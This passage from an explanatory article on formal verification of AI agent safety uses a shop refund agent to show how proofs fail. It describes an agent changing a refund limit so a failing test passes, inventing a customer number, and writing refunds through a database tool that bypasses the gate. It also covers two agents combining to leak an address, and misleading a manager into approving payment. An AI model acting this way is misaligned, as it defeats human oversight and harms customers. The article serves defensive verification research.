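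*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives another limit, which would hold even with unlimited computing power. Any fixed formal system can describe only so much information, so some individual cases are too complex for it to settle, though a gate with three conditions is far simpler than those cases.

### The assumptions behind a proof

Proofs about the software around a language model avoid most of these problems. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the framework reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only listed tools and stops after a set number of steps, whatever actions of four permitted types the language model returns. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path.

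Moon and Varshney also list what they had to trust without proof, including the policy, Dafny itself and the assumption that every outside effect passes through the framework. The shop's proof has similar gaps, and each can lead to a bad refund.

One assumption is complete mediation, which means that the agent has no way around the gate. Suppose the shop's accounts department runs a program each night that pays every refund listed in a database table. The agent has a reporting tool whose database account can, by mistake, write as well as read. The agent uses it to add a $500 refund to the table, and the program pays the refund at midnight. The gate doesn't block the payment because the agent never called `issue_refund`. To close this route, the shop could make the reporting account read-only and send the nightly payments through the gate.

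Moon and Varshney also recommend running the verified framework in a sandbox, in case an agent gets around the framework. Sandboxes have flaws too. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a weakness in Linux that let a program gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

The gate also needs true inputs. Suppose `verify_identity` takes a customer number and reports whether that customer has passed a security check today. A customer doesn't give a number, so the agent invents one, as agents sometimes did on τ-bench. By chance, the number belongs to somebody who passed the check an hour ago. The tool reports a pass, the gate records it, and the shop pays the wrong person. According to the gate's record, the agent obeyed R1. The shop could prevent this by taking the number from the customer's login instead of the tool call.

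A wrong tool description can break R3. In the formal model, `look_up_order` only reads. Suppose a new version also refreshes the order from the payment provider's records, which take a day to show a refund. The agent refunds an order and looks it up again, which resets the "refunded" field to "no". The gate checks only that field before each payment, so it allows a second refund. A gate that kept its own list of refunds would have blocked it.

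A formal model can leave out an effect. Moon and Varshney used language models to write their specifications from a template, and one agent they tested had effects that the template had no field for. In one version of the process, the language model left the nearest field empty. The rule about that field then applied to nothing, so the rule passed Dafny and all three of the team's quality tests.

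These assumptions also matter for agents that use the web. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. A formal gate could have prevented such actions only if every web request had passed through it. For a rule such as "visit only these test sites", that and a correct list of sites would have been enough. A rule such as "read pages but change nothing" would also need an accurate description of what each request does, which depends on the website, since the same kind of click can open a page on one site and submit a form on another.

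The guarantee holds only if the gate that runs is the one the shop verified. Suppose the refund policy is in a repository where a coding agent works, and the agent changes the limit from $100 to $1,000 to make a failing test pass. When the gate reloads the policy, it will allow a $900 refund without a manager's approval. The proof about the old policy is still valid, but the gate no longer uses that policy.

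Xavier and colleagues consider an attacker who edits a workflow to add a branch that skips the human approval step. Agentproof can catch the new branch if the release system always runs the check and the attacker can't alter Agentproof or the release system. Xavier and colleagues know of no real attack of this kind, and they haven't tested whether a skilled attacker could design a workflow that passes all their checks.

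### Harm from permitted actions

Even if all these assumptions hold, an agent can do harm through a series of actions that are each permitted. Suppose a customer lets the shop give a courier either her phone number or her address, but not both. The agent sends the phone number on Monday and the address on Tuesday. The gate can block the second message only if it keeps a record of the first.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on an open model against a consent rule that depends on combinations of actions. The agent broke the rule in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's request made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the actions' combined effect prevented every violation. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the failures of this kind that the team tried, but a company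 that relies on this is relying on the model's behaviour.

For rules that compare several runs, like the one against revealing a customer's fraud flag, even a gate with a perfect memory isn't enough. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but may not reveal why the user is busy. In this version of the example, the assistant sees two almost identical calendars:

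| | Calendar A | Calendar B |
|---|---|---|
| Free times | Tuesday and Thursday | Tuesday and Thursday |
| Reason Wednesday is busy | Team meeting | Confidential interview |
| Time the assistant offers | Tuesday | Thursday |

Both offers are acceptable because the user is free on both days. The problem is visible only by comparing the two runs. The assistant's choice depends on the reason for Wednesday's appointment, so an outsider who knows the pattern can learn about the interview.

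Pandey and colleagues prove that no gate can catch this from a single run without false alarms. The rule requires any two runs with the same free times to produce the same offer, so a single run can't break it. A gate that checks each run alone and never blocks an acceptable one therefore can't block any run. None of the six existing guardrails the team surveyed compares runs. Nine language models acting as judges almost always approved the actions when shown them one at a time, but detected the problem when shown both runs together.

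The simplest solution is probably to give the assistant a calendar without the reasons, since its choice can't depend on something it has never read. If it needs the reasons for other work, developers can test it before deployment on pairs of calendars that differ only in the reasons. Because the model's choices are partly random, developers would need to test each calendar many times.

### Two safe agents that break a rule together

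The shop's rule that a home address never reaches an outside email can fail in a similar way if the shop has two agents. Suppose one agent can read customers' addresses but can't send email, while the other can email anyone but can't read the records. The shop can prove that neither agent alone can break the rule, even if its language model makes the worst possible choices.

The shop then lets the agents send each other messages. A stranger emails to ask where a certain customer lives, and the mail agent passes the question to the records agent. The records agent looks up the address, and the mail agent forwards it to the stranger. Each agent used only its permitted tools. The proof about the mail agent depended on that agent having no source of addresses, and the new channel gave it one.

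Franco and Gershenson prove more generally that agents which are safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. The shop could verify both agents as one system, but their states would multiply, as they do with parallel branches. It would usually be easier to add a rule that the records agent never puts an address in a message to the mail agent. A gate between the agents could enforce this rule if the records tool labels addresses and the labels stay with the data. The shop could then prove the original rule for the mail agent, assuming the gate works.

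Recent work can prove more about who authorised an action than about whether the authorisation was justified. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), protected actions need a signed authorisation, and a verifier rejects every invalid one. The guarantee requires that every protected action go through the verifier, that the verifier be trusted, and that each signer's credentials be controlled separately. Signers must also be honest, because a compromised one can sign a false claim that satisfies the policy. If the shop had an agent that signed "a manager has approved this", an attacker who fooled that agent could get a $500 refund even though the verifier worked correctly. The tests used artificial tasks, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice.

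### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The shop's proofs cover what its software does, but some researchers want proofs about what AI does to the physical world. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that chips should run powerful AI programs only if those programs have a proof of safety, and that machines that make DNA should also require such a proof to work.

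*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out an approach that requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) already described verification as checking a system against a property in a model of its environment. The refund agent's proof needs only a small model, in which a customer passes or fails the identity check and a manager approves the refund or doesn't. A proof about a machine that makes DNA would need a model that includes the human body.

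Critics object that nobody can build such a model accurately enough. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, the verifier would have to know what it might do in a living person. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, one much simpler than a human cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said the proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects earlier versions of the objection, including the argument that nobody can reliably connect an agent's actions to their results without a complete physical model of the world. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Tegmark himself co-wrote, warns that designers know an AI system's environment only partially at best.

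Critics also point out that engineers who use formal verification in the physical world prove much less than this. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check could rule out design errors in that part, but it couldn't prove that the rover would land safely.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates some of this. Its world model doesn't have to be complete, and it can assume the worst where knowledge is missing. The refund agent's proof does the same when it assumes that the language model may make any tool call. That assumption does little harm because the gate still allows every proper refund. But a DNA model that treated every poorly understood sequence as dangerous might block most new research. The proposal therefore depends on finding models that are cautious enough to be right but precise enough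 to permit useful work, and nobody has come close to finding one for biology.

Supporters also reply that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify instead of verifying existing ones. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool extracted a Python program from the network, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example. The proof covers only the extracted program, so a company would have to use that program instead of the network. Extracting a program that can judge customers' complaints would be far harder.

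Supporters have since been right about one important point, AI's progress in proving theorems. In 2024, they expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at this by 2026. The AI-written proofs about Signal's code and Fermat's Last Theorem suggest that this was, if anything, too cautious. AI is also making verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to create a tool in two months that finished second in the 2026 neural network competition.

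Reducing the computation needed for proofs has done much less to improve world models. In one test from the same competition, verifiers had to prove that a neural network controller keeps a small drone stable. The drone was represented by a second small neural network, trained to approximate the physics of flight. A verifier can prove that the controller works with this approximation, but somebody still has to check how closely the approximation matches a real drone.

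Moon and Varshney avoid the problem by proving only which actions can leave the software, without predicting their effects on the world. Their guarantee doesn't weaken when the language model becomes more capable, but its usefulness depends on keeping the list of permitted actions narrow. If the list includes "run any command", the proof rules out very little. Dantas and colleagues find that no current method for agents is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the rules and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

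Moon and Varshney also leave out deception and manipulation, which depend on what the agent's words mean. A verified gate can stop the refund agent from paying $500 without a manager's approval, but not from misleading the manager into approving the payment.
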